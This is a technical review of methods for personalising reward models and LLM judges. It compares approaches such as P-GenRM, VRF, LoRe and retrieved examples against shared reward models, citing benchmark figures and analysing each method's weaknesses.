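Many benchmarks use a language model to judge answers in place of the user. How well this works depends mainly on whether the judge is told what the user wants. On the pairs in *Personalized RewardBench*, the judge received each person's criteria and chose the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5% of cases. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two human annotators followed the same written guidelines to rate errors in personalised answers. Their agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

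This is good evidence that language models can apply written criteria, but these were fairly easy cases. The annotators in the first study also judged by the criteria, and one answer in each pair was deliberately written to avoid them. The judge was more lenient towards those answers, giving them an average score of 0.39 out of 1, compared with the annotators' 0.12. The judge may be less reliable when two answers cover the criteria about equally well, as a policy's candidates often do.

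Judges can also favour popular taste over the criteria they are given. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write two sets of criteria for each comparison, one justifying the user's choice and one justifying the opposite choice. On unfamiliar topics, GPT-4.1 picked the matching answer 95.7% of the time with the first set but 89.3% with the second. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained to follow such criteria scored about 97% with both. These figures are probably all higher than they would be with criteria from real users, because GPT-4o had seen both answers when it wrote its criteria.

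Without explicit criteria, the results are much worse. In an appendix to *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He gave a 4-billion-parameter language model a description of each user and had it compare candidate news headlines. It picked the one closer to the user's own headline 49.9% of the time. Choosing among 30 candidates by knockout tournament improved the paper's ROUGE measure by only 1.3% over choosing at random.

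The stronger language model's scores barely correlated with ROUGE on the same task, but it ranked the user's real headline among the top five of 30 in 34.7% of cases. That is about twice the rate expected by chance, though Zhang and He call it a failure. Choosing the headline the model scored highest gave a ROUGE score of 0.144. The appendix reports 0.134 for random choice in one place and 0.155 in another, so the model did either slightly better or slightly worse than chance, depending on which figure is correct.

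People's own ratings provide evidence that doesn't depend on ROUGE. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers who used a personalised tool for writing literature reports. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Language-model judges never predicted these ratings better than always guessing the most common one. The interviews also revealed nine kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed, such as overstating how much the user already knew.

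*Puda* (2026), a study of personal-data sharing, falls between these extremes. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how well outputs matched a user's preferences, and its ratings correlated at 0.53 with the average of eight human raters, who also agreed only moderately with one another. Such a judge's ratings, averaged over many outputs, might reveal a large difference between two systems, but they would be unreliable for choosing an answer for one user.

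A simulated user's preferences can change depending on which language model acts as the judge. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) had two language models play the same 1,050 students and compare the same answers. Their simulated clicks matched only 64% to 68% of the time, while random clicks would match 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from randomness deliberately added to the clicks. Even so, a method tuned to one model's version of a user may work much less well for the other model's version.

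### Cancelling a judge's bias

A judge can also score confident writing as personalised. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a language model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. The judge's average personalisation score rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

Their benchmark cancels such biases by assigning preferences at random. Each simulated user has traits $a_{u,i}$ that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm. A hidden table $C$ converts these traits into preferences about answers, such as how persuasive they should be. If $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for how strongly answer $y$ shows style $j$, the user's reward is

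$$r_u(y) = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}\,J_j(y).$$

Every entry of $C$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the researchers draw a new table for each run. An answer written without any information about the user can't depend on $C$, so its expected reward is zero, however biased the judge is. For example, a judge that overrates persuasive answers raises the reward on runs where enthusiastic users want persuasion and lowers it equally on runs where they don't.

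This removes the main weakness of *Personalized RewardBench*, where a model can score 75% without any information about the user. Spohn and colleagues tested complete writing systems instead of reward models. The best system used a classifier to predict each user's preferred style from their earlier prompts. It served 1.79 users better than the unpersonalised model for every user it served worse. The same random tables could produce preference pairs on which any shared reward model would average 50%, so a higher score would have to come from information about the users.

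This design makes the benchmark less realistic. People who write casually may well tend to like casual answers, and a reward model that uses this association could serve user B well from the first message, but it would get no credit for that on this benchmark.

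## Can a reward model be chosen or assembled separately for each user?

A few dozen choices from a new user can be enough to fit a reward model to them if most of the model has already been learned from other people's data. The strongest evidence comes from simulated users. On choices made by real people, the best methods gain only one or two percentage points over a shared model. Some methods pick one existing model for the user, others blend several, and some keep updating while the system is in use.

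### Borrowing another user's model

The simplest procedure is to reuse, unchanged, the reward model of the existing user whose preferences are closest to the new user's. Dong and colleagues tried this on Personal-LLM with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from each new user. The reused model was only marginally more accurate than the shared one.

Personal-LLM has only eight base users, so even the closest match may have quite different tastes. A company with a million users would have closer matches to choose from, but picking one of a million models based on 30 choices risks severe selection bias. In PRISM, few people judged the same answers, so to find a match, a team would have to run every existing user's model on the new user's pairs.

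GPO did much better in the same test. It uses a six-layer transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), which takes a new user's recorded choices as input and predicts new ones without further training. With 30 to 300 pairs, it came close to the accuracy of a separate reward model trained on all of the user's data.

That result is hard to reconcile with GPO's performance on Personal-LLM, where on average it did no better than the shared model for users it had seen in training. It also failed to learn the opposing preferences in P-SOUPS, however much training data it had. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so real people would probably have to supply more pairs.

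### Ten choices and three candidates

A team can give each candidate model a weight instead of committing to one model, and update the weights as the user makes choices. Suppose three reward models, P, Q and R, start with equal weights for user B. After each choice, the team multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the answer B chose, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it assumes that one of the three models describes B correctly.

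For simplicity, say that each model always gives a 70% probability to the answer it favours. If P and Q predict B's first choice correctly and R doesn't, the weights become 41%, 41% and 18%. After $n$ choices, the weight of model $m$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_m(\text{choice}_i) = e^{-n\bar L_m},$$

where $\bar L_m$ is the model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to B's actual choice. A different rule, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, adopt from an earlier method called HyRe, leaves out the $n$ and makes the weight proportional to $e^{-\bar L_m}$. The two rules give very different weights after ten choices.

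| Model | Choices predicted correctly | Weight by Bayes' rule (%) | Weight by average loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 66 | 37 |
| Q | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 29 |

Under Bayes' rule, P has more than half of the weight. Since all three models are equally confident, averaging them always gives the same ranking as using P alone. Under the average-loss rule, Q and R together outweigh P whenever they agree. More data wouldn't change this, because an average loss doesn't grow with the number of choices.

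Whether it is better to pick one model or combine several depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. If the models' true accuracies for B are 70%, 60% and 40%, and their errors are independent, picking the model that best predicts ten of B's choices gives an average accuracy of about 66% on future pairs. The average-loss weights nearly always amount to a majority vote here, which gives 60%. But if all three models are 70% accurate, picking one gives 70% and voting gives 78%, because the models rarely make the same mistake. Models trained on the same data share many errors, so the real benefit of voting would be smaller.

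Averaging can also reverse the preference of the model with the most weight when the models differ in confidence. If P gives the casual note a 45% chance and both Q and R give it 90%, the Bayesian blend gives it 60%. The blend can therefore use information from Q and R when P is nearly indifferent. The main danger of Bayes' rule is that it treats the ten choices as independent, so the weights will be too extreme if several of the choices come from one conversation.

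### Finding things to weigh

Luo and colleagues apply their rule to a much larger set of candidates, which they extract from ordinary preference data without knowing who made each choice. A language model represents each answer as a list of numbers. For each of 550,000 pairs of answers, they subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction is a base reward that scores an answer by how far it lies along it. The analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction is good, so both ends must be considered.

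Some of these directions correspond to recognisable qualities. With a 2-billion-parameter model, one direction ranked 96% of pairs correctly in a test of humour, compared with 69% for a single reward model trained on the same data. But Luo and colleagues used the test pairs themselves to choose the best of 100 directions for each quality, and some tests have little more than 80 pairs. If all 100 directions ranked pairs at random, the best would be expected to score about 64% on a test of that size. Chance can't explain the humour result, but it could explain smaller gains, such as the rise from 82% to 88% for linguistic creativity.

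When Luo and colleagues combined the directions for new preferences, the result was more accurate than a single reward model or earlier ensembles. But the average-loss rule probably limits the benefit. With 100 candidates whose losses range from 0.4 to 1.0, the best gets less than twice the weight of the worst, so the blend is close to a plain average.

Barreto and colleagues found a reason to learn base rewards from data that identifies which user made each choice. They simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Their model learned base rewards from these users' choices and then fitted a new user's weights. Fitting the weights while the base rewards stay fixed is logistic regression, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum.

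With ten choices from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of the remaining choices correctly. Refitting the last layer of a shared reward model to the same ten choices did no better than leaving it unchanged. If half of all users like adverbs and half dislike them, pooled training does little to preserve information about adverbs, and no weighting can recover a feature that the model has discarded. Luo and colleagues' directions may avoid this problem for qualities such as humour, which language models already represent, but perhaps not for more unusual tastes.

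Networks with three to five extra layers also did badly, probably because ten choices are too few to fit so many parameters. With a few dozen base rewards, 30 choices were enough for good accuracy, and more choices helped only slightly.

Barreto and colleagues then tested whether this accuracy led to better selections. Two larger language models generated 40 answers to each prompt, and the personalised and shared reward models each selected one. The simulated users preferred the personalised model's selection more often, and its advantage grew with more candidates. This is encouraging because the candidates and the training answers came from different language models. However, each simulated user's preferences were exactly a weighted sum of features, as the method assumes, and contained no noise.

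A harder test used existing reward models as simulated users, with one left out of training to serve as the new user. With 50 choices from the new user, the method matched or beat the shared model in most cases. However, the test excluded pairs on which two or fewer simulated users disagreed with the majority, and this exclusion favours personalisation.

### Learning a good starting point

When a user has supplied only a few pairs, the fitted weights depend heavily on where fitting starts. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, trains the starting point itself. It splits each training user's pairs into two sets, one for fitting and one for checking, and repeats two steps:

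1. Start from the common weights $w_0$ and take a few small steps to reduce the error on the user's fitting pairs. With one step, this gives $w_u = w_0 - \alpha\nabla L_u^{\text{fit}}(w_0)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
2. Measure the error of $w_u$ on the checking pairs, then adjust $w_0$ and the base rewards so that the same few steps would have worked better.

A new user goes through only the first step. Because the fitting is brief, $w_u$ stays fairly close to $w_0$, which protects against overfitting to a handful of choices.

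The second step gives more weight to users whose checking pairs the adapted model still predicts badly, so that common tastes don't dominate the starting point. This may help users with minority tastes, but giving extra weight to users who choose carelessly would make the starting point worse for everyone. On PRISM, the method scored about one point higher than the shared model.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

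Two users can have the same best-fitting weights although one has made 19 consistent choices and the other only three. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* represents each user, as VPL does, by a bell-shaped distribution over possible tastes. Its encoder turns each of the user's pairs into an estimate with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The method (VRF) then combines them:

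$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Pairs with a small variance get more weight, and each additional pair reduces the overall variance. VRF compares the resulting distribution with a small set of learned prototypes, each with its own base reward. The closer a prototype is to the user, the more weight its base reward gets.

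VRF had the highest accuracy on all three datasets in the paper. It beat the shared model by about five percentage points on Personal-LLM's most diverse users, two on TL;DR and 1.7 on PRISM (61.8% against 60.1%). With a single pair from each new PRISM user, it was 1.9 points ahead of PAL, the next-best method in that test. It also had the highest win rate in best-of-N, even for users with only three to five pairs. The PRISM participants presumably didn't judge the best-of-N answers, so the win rates are weaker evidence of what they would have liked.

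Much of the gain on PRISM depends on VRF's training loss. When a pair's score varies a lot between base rewards, VRF shrinks the predicted preference towards 50%, so the pair has less influence on training. Using the ordinary loss instead lowered accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below the shared model's. Zhang and He's per-user models likewise improved a lot when they learned to discount examples they couldn't predict.

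Once the model is trained, the shrinking changes only its confidence, not which answer ranks higher. On PRISM, VRF's predicted probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. A system could use these probabilities to decide when to ask the user another question or fall back on the shared model, though the paper doesn't test either use.

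The formula for combining pairs, however, lowers the variance of the estimate even when a user's choices conflict. Suppose one choice suggests a taste of +1 and another suggests −1, each with a variance of 1. The combined estimate is 0 with a variance of 0.5, which places the user in the middle with greater certainty, when the user may want formal letters and casual jokes. The encoder processes each pair separately, so it can't detect the conflict.

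### Inferring a reward in context

GPO, VPL and VRF all estimate a new user's tastes by running the user's choices through a trained network. This is fast. VRF's estimate takes 0.6 milliseconds per user once a language model has processed the pairs, while LoRe, PAL and PReF need about 100 milliseconds to fit their weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) examines whether such a network works for users unlike any in its training data.

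They analyse a simplified transformer with one layer. Let $d_j$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $j$, and let $z_j$ be +1 or −1 depending on which one the user chose. The network averages $z_j d_j$ over the user's choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to estimate the user's weights $\theta$. With unlimited choices, the average approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top\theta)\,d\big].$$

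The tanh function flattens out, which compresses strong preferences. If there is one feature and $d$ is always +1 or −1, a weight of 1 gives an average of 0.46, and a weight of 4 gives 0.96. The weight is four times as large, but the average only about doubles, so no fixed multiplier recovers both weights. With several features, the compression can distort their relative importance and change which answer scores higher. Sun and colleagues prove that for some users the error remains even with unlimited data.

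The proof covers only the simplified network, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that adapting to new users from choices alone is impossible even for expressive transformers. Under the same model of how people choose, ordinary logistic regression recovers $\theta$ from enough varied pairs, so the choices contain the necessary information. But the experiments show that a standard network can also adapt poorly in practice. GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers trained for this task, predicted 92.5% of choices by simulated users like those in its training data but only 69.4% for a different kind of user.

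Adding response times lowered the first figure slightly, to 90.5%, and raised the second to 87.5%. In the standard model of decision-making, dividing the average choice by the average response time undoes the compression, because the result is proportional to the strength of the preference. With real data from 42 people choosing between foods, response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 63% to 71% after 16 choices.

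The theory needs several people with the same tastes to answer each question, so that their choices and response times can be averaged. A single user would have to answer the same question repeatedly. Response times are also harder to interpret when people choose between a chatbot's answers than when they choose between snacks, because a long answer takes longer to read even when the preference is clear.

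### Routers that choose by prompt

Several systems choose among reward models during training. The best known, LASeR, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must work out which slot machine pays best by playing them. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that looks best against learning more about the others. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, gave the system four reward models and repeated these steps:

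1. Take a batch of prompts and average their embeddings into a single context vector $c$.
2. For each reward model $k$, calculate $\hat\theta_k^\top c + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$ and choose the model with the highest total. The first term is the payoff predicted from past batches. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the system tries that model on similar prompts.
3. Let the policy write 30 answers to each prompt, rank them with the chosen reward model and train the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO.
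4. Record the negative of the training loss as the payoff and update $\hat\theta_k$ and $A_k$.

On three reasoning tests, a policy trained this way averaged 76.3%. The average was 74.9% when the policy was trained with the reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard, and 73.7% when it was trained on the average of all four models' scores.

The payoff in the last step is a questionable measure of a reward model's quality. A low training loss means the policy easily learned the reward model's rankings, whether or not anyone agrees with them. For example, a reward model that always preferred the longer answer would be very easy to learn from.

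*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) keeps this payoff, but its BayesianRouter starts with information about each reward model's strengths and chooses a model for every pair of answers instead of every batch. Before training the policy, Wu and Lu run four reward models on about 50,000 pairs with known labels and record which models get each pair right. They train a small network on these records to predict which model to trust. The network summarises each model $n$ as a vector $\mu_n$.

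During training, the router treats $\mu_n$ as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over the model's true strengths. For each new pair, it draws one random vector $w_n$ from each model's distribution and uses the model with the highest $h^\top w_n$, where $h$ represents the prompt and both answers. It then updates that model's distribution with the payoff. This method, called Thompson sampling, sometimes tries a model with uncertain strengths because its random draw gives a high value, but this happens less often as evidence accumulates.

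| Source of the training labels | AlpacaEval-2 (win rate, %) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model on each test | 61.9 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter without online learning | 61.6 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a judge prefers the trained policy's answers to the original policy's, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Here LASeR does worse than the best single reward model on every test. This may be partly because Wu and Lu identified the best model from the results, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had relied on a leaderboard.

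The router's advantage depends heavily on how similar the data are to its training data. On pairs similar to its training pairs, the version without online learning chose a reward model that gave the correct label 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On a different benchmark, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%, a difference of eight pairs in 2,939. Online learning raised the router's accuracy on that benchmark by a further 0.3 percentage points.

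LASeR and BayesianRouter don't show that choosing a reward model for each user works. LASeR chooses one for each batch, and BayesianRouter chooses one for each pair of answers. Neither takes account of who is asking, and the payoff never includes a user's opinion. If users A and B typed the same prompt and received the same two answers, BayesianRouter would have no basis for treating them differently.

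### Learning from one user's choices over time

A bandit could personalise the choice of reward model by showing user B two answers, one picked by each of two models, and counting which B prefers. But this could take many rounds. If B prefers the better model's picks 55% of the time, that model has only a 65% chance of being ahead after 15 rounds. Meanwhile, B has to read the worse model's picks. The bandit would learn faster if it also used what other users had revealed about their preferences.

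*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses a system that does this. The system assumes the same kind of reward as LoRe and PReF, where $\lambda_u$ denotes user $u$'s weights on the shared base rewards. In each round, a user sees a few answers from their current policy and picks one. The system then refits the base rewards and everyone's weights to all choices so far, and updates the policies. It has no exploration bonus because the policies' own randomness supplies enough variety.

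Kang measures regret, the difference in value to the user between the best available answer and the one the system ranks highest. If users are diverse enough, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. The system therefore essentially stops making large mistakes after a limited number of them.

Users are diverse enough if the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_u\lambda_u^\top]$ has full rank, which means that every combination of base rewards matters to at least some users. Strong disagreement about one base reward isn't enough. Suppose the base rewards are formality and humour, and users A and B have weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They disagree completely about formality, but neither cares about humour, so their choices can't be used to learn which answers are funny. Adding user C, with weights of (0, 1), satisfies the condition.

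Kang also states that diversity is necessary, and that without a somewhat weaker version of this condition, regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds for any system in a broad class. This necessity claim is doubtful. The theorems assume that every user's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin, and that the possible reward models form a closed and bounded set. Under those assumptions, two models that give all existing users nearly the same scores must also recommend the same answers to them. An error about humour then adds no regret for A and B, so the weaker condition seems to hold automatically. Kang's companion theorem for learning from a fixed dataset also needs only these two assumptions, with no diversity condition.

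Diversity matters more clearly for new users, whom the theorems don't cover because the theorems assume a fixed set of users. If a system has learned only from A and B, it has no base reward for humour, so no weighting will make it serve C well. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, accuracy for new users rose as more people contributed to training, which fits this explanation.

Kang's online simulation used ten users who met the condition, and their regret levelled off as predicted. It didn't include a group that failed the condition, so it doesn't test whether diversity is necessary. It also ran for 400,000 rounds, about 40,000 choices per user, so it gives little indication of how well the system would serve someone who has made only 15 choices.

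## Is a personalised reward model better than a shared one, or than showing examples?

Instead of choosing among LoRe, PAL and VPL, a team could use one shared reward model for everyone, or use no reward model and put examples of the user's past choices or writing in the prompt (in-context learning). Personalised reward models do much better than a shared one when simulated users disagree strongly. On real people's choices, the older personalised designs often do worse than a shared model, and the best new ones do a few points better. For writing paper titles, retrieved examples worked better than any reward model once the policy had at least 3 billion parameters.

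### How much is there to gain?

Personalisation works only if users disagree with each other and each user is consistent enough to predict. The possible improvement, which Dong and colleagues call the "room for personalization", is the gap between a shared model's accuracy and how often the user would make the same choice again.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement (%) | Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority (%) | Users' agreement with the majority (%) | Consistency |
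|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100 | 98 | 51–59 | Perfect (simulated) |
| TL;DR | 49 | 27 | 81–87 | Unknown |
| Personal-LLM | 87 | 16 | 33–93 | Perfect (simulated) |

A shared model that learned the majority's choice on every P-SOUPS pair would still match each user only 51% to 59% of the time, so perfect personalisation could add more than 40 points. On Personal-LLM, the shared model averaged 72%, which leaves 28 points to gain. On TL;DR, the gain would be only 3 to 9 points above the majority vote if people are no more than 90% consistent, which Dong and colleagues think is probable. Their 90% is a rough guess based on reliability scores for questionnaires.

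*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistent people's preferences are. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

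A reward model can be right more often than a user is consistent. If a user picks their usual answer with probability $p$ each time, two choices agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

but a model that always predicts the usual answer is right with probability $p$. If every pair is equally uncertain, 68% agreement means that $p$ is 80%. If the user is certain about some pairs and in effect tosses a coin on the others, the best possible accuracy is only 68%. The true limit lies between these two figures. Shared models rank about 64% of PRISM pairs correctly, so if PRISM's participants are about this consistent, perfect personalisation would add between 4 and 16 points.

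### Compared with a shared reward model

The choice of method broadly mattered more where users disagreed more. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36% on the dataset with the most disagreement, while on TL;DR every method that trained a reward model did about equally well. The user-embedding model was the most accurate on all three datasets, beating separate models for each user by up to 6%.

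Disagreement between users doesn't guarantee that a personalised reward model will help, because the method must also be able to learn from that disagreement. Putting the user's ID before the prompt didn't work on P-SOUPS, even with more training data.

Rezk and colleagues found that no personalised method beat the shared model on PRISM or Pref-LaMP. On TL;DR, however, PAL beat the shared model by 13 points and LoRe beat it by 9.

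These leads are surprising, given how little room for improvement Dong and colleagues found on TL;DR. Rezk and colleagues describe their TL;DR users as having "binary stylistic preferences", which sounds more like Li and colleagues' rule-based users, who always wanted either the longer or the shorter summary, than like annotators choosing freely. If 70% of users want long summaries and the rest want short ones, a shared model can't do much better than 70%, which is close to the 74% that the shared model scored. LoRe's success may therefore depend on an unusually simple kind of disagreement.

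The best results on real people's choices come from *P-GenRM*, which uses the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data from PersonalRewardBench. All the models in this table have 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| GPO | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Shared design with a SynthesizeMe persona as input | 69.8 | 62.8 |
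| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 judgements | 75.9 | 68.1 |

P-GenRM writes a new persona and rubric for each request, based on three of the user's past choices. It first learned to do this from examples written by OpenAI's o3 model. It then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards for choosing the right answer and for covering the user's stated preferences. In the last row, it averages 16 judgements based on the user's own history and 8 based on the histories of similar users. Averaging 32 judgements from the user's own history gave almost the same accuracy (75.6% and 67.7%), so using similar users' histories mainly saves computation.

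Some of the personalised model's lead over the shared one may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from knowing the user. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, o3 reasoned step by step and predicted 62.4% of choices without any information about the user. Writing a persona first raised this to 64.0%, and adding the user's stated requirements and scoring priorities raised it to 66.2%. Information about the user therefore added about two to four points.

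Other results suggest that the user's own history matters more than this. When P-GenRM used only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. However, some of that drop could come from the other users' histories misleading the model, rather than from the loss of the user's own history. Training the same kind of model without any history would separate the two effects.

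P-GenRM also needs enough data from each user. With one past choice per user it scored 59.8% on Chatbot Arena, and with two it scored 64.6%, both below the shared model. With three it scored 72.7%, and a fourth did not improve the score.

### Showing examples to the model that writes

Rezk and colleagues also tested in-context learning on Pref-LaMP by putting eight of the author's earlier examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or for their relevance to the new abstract. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores of the resulting titles.

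| Policy's parameters | No guidance | Best reward-guided method | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.32 | 41.40 | 38.17 | 39.95 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.83 | 45.47 | 43.09 | 43.96 |
| 3 billion | 44.86 | 45.16 | 45.63 | 46.82 |
| 7 billion | 45.46 | 45.97 | 47.42 | 48.90 |

With the largest policy, retrieved examples raised ROUGE-1 by 3.4 points over unguided text, while LoRe and the shared model each raised it by 0.5. A team using reward-guided decoding for this task would therefore gain nothing from personalising the reward, and would do better to use retrieved examples.

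Showing examples to the smallest policy didn't raise ROUGE-1, though retrieved examples slightly raised ROUGE-L (by 0.9 points) and BERTScore (by 0.5). A very small model may be able to copy the form of the examples but have trouble keeping to the new abstract when the prompt is long.

The comparison favours examples in one respect, because the largest policy, which processed the examples, was much larger than the reward models. Rezk and colleagues also didn't combine the two methods. A policy could write several titles with examples in its prompt, and a reward model could then choose among them.

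It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the person. Random examples from the same author added 2.0 points with the largest policy, and choosing relevant ones added another 1.5. An author's earlier papers on the same subject probably have titles that share some technical terms, which would raise word overlap even if the policy learned nothing about style. Testing relevant examples from other authors would help separate the two effects.

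Examples can also lower scores sharply. When *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) used random examples on the LaMP title task behind Pref-LaMP, ROUGE-1 fell from 44.3 to 16.2, though an automatic judge's score rose slightly, from 1.13 to 1.27. A fall this large probably means that the model added other text to its titles or continued the list of examples. A team should therefore check the output format before concluding that examples don't work.

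### Showing examples to a model that judges

Dong and colleagues got much worse results from retrieved examples. They showed a language model the user's three most relevant past choices and asked which of two new answers the user would prefer. Its accuracy was close to chance on all three datasets, even though the simulated users in two of them were perfectly consistent.

They attribute this to the limits of their 7-billion-parameter model, from the LLaMA-2 family released in 2023. Rezk and colleagues' largest policy was about the same size, but it was newer and trained to follow instructions. The tasks also differ, because a model can write a title by imitating the length, punctuation and vocabulary of the examples, but to judge answers it has to work out why the user preferred one to another and apply that reason to a different question.

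In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models follow the preferences shown in a user's history. They trained models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters to score answers after reading a simulated user's past choices between pairs of answers. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history, which reversed the user's apparent tastes. On average, 86% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same.

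The models did use the history. In one case, including it raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. The models had probably memorised users by the questions in their histories, without learning which answers those users liked.

Wang and colleagues propose changing some of the reward model's weights for each user instead. If $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers in past pair $i$, the user's weights are

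$$W_u = W_0 + \eta \sum_i v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top,$$

where $W_0$ holds the common weights, $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a direction that the model associates with high reward. New answers that resemble the chosen ones score higher, and those that resemble the rejected ones score lower. Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the sum, so the history pushes every prediction the opposite way. In the experiments, 78% of initially correct predictions changed after the swap.

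The table gives accuracy on new pairs for the 0.5-billion-parameter models. In UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, simulated users care about different qualities of an answer.

| Reward model | UF-P-2 (%) | UF-P-4 (%) | Personal-LLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past pairs in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Weights changed for each user | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

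These are large gains over the shared model, but the simulated users disagree so much that the shared model does no better than chance on two of the datasets. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might make better use of the labels.

Larger models seem to make better use of past choices, but only when told how. In the P-GenRM experiments, adding past choices to the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge raised its accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. The stronger o3 model scored 64.5% on Chatbot Arena and 56.3% on PRISM with a simple prompt, and 69.1% and 63.9% when it had to infer a persona and criteria from the user's history first. Without any training, o3 with the second prompt scored slightly higher than the trained shared model on both datasets.

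Inferring a person's criteria appears to be harder than applying them. *P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) gave four language models, including GPT-4o, a person's history and a new question, and asked them to choose between a checklist that justified the person's actual choice and one that justified the opposite. They were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Given the correct checklist, they picked the answer the person preferred 81% to 87% of the time.

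### A checklist for each question

Seo and Lee's method, P-Check, trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write such a checklist from a summary of the user's past choices and the current question. This model marks each criterion as essential, important or optional. A second language model scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores.

To create the training labels, Seo and Lee work out which criteria separate the user's chosen answer from answers written for people with very different tastes. They add up each answer's scores on the checklist, then remove one criterion at a time. The more a removal narrows the gap between the chosen answer's total and the others', the more weight that criterion gets. This should favour criteria specific to the user over general ones such as correct grammar, which all the answers may meet.

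P-Check ranked 65.1% of PRISM pairs correctly with an 8-billion-parameter judge, compared with 58.2% for VPL and 54.2% for PAL. The comparison didn't include a plain shared reward model. In other papers, shared models scored 63% to 64% on PersonalRewardBench's version of PRISM, so P-Check's lead over a shared model is probably only one or two points.

Its advantage was larger on BESPOKE, a dataset it hadn't trained on, where it scored 75.5% and the next-best method scored 61.4%. This suggests that written criteria carry over to new kinds of question better than learned user embeddings do.

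### Do the new methods produce better text?

P-GenRM, P-Check and a third method, EXACT, all report better personalised text, but none compares its text with text guided by an ordinary shared reward model. All their results also come from automatic measures.

The P-GenRM paper used its reward model's scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated how well the policy's answers suited each user, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.95 to 3.32 with DPO and to 3.35 with reinforcement learning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither trained this way, scored 3.16 and 3.21.

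Every policy in this test had the user's past preferences in its prompt, so training with P-GenRM raised ratings beyond what examples alone achieved. But training with a shared reward model might have raised them too, since judges tend to reward general quality. The paper's narrow confidence intervals reflect only variation across five repeats of the evaluation, not differences between users.

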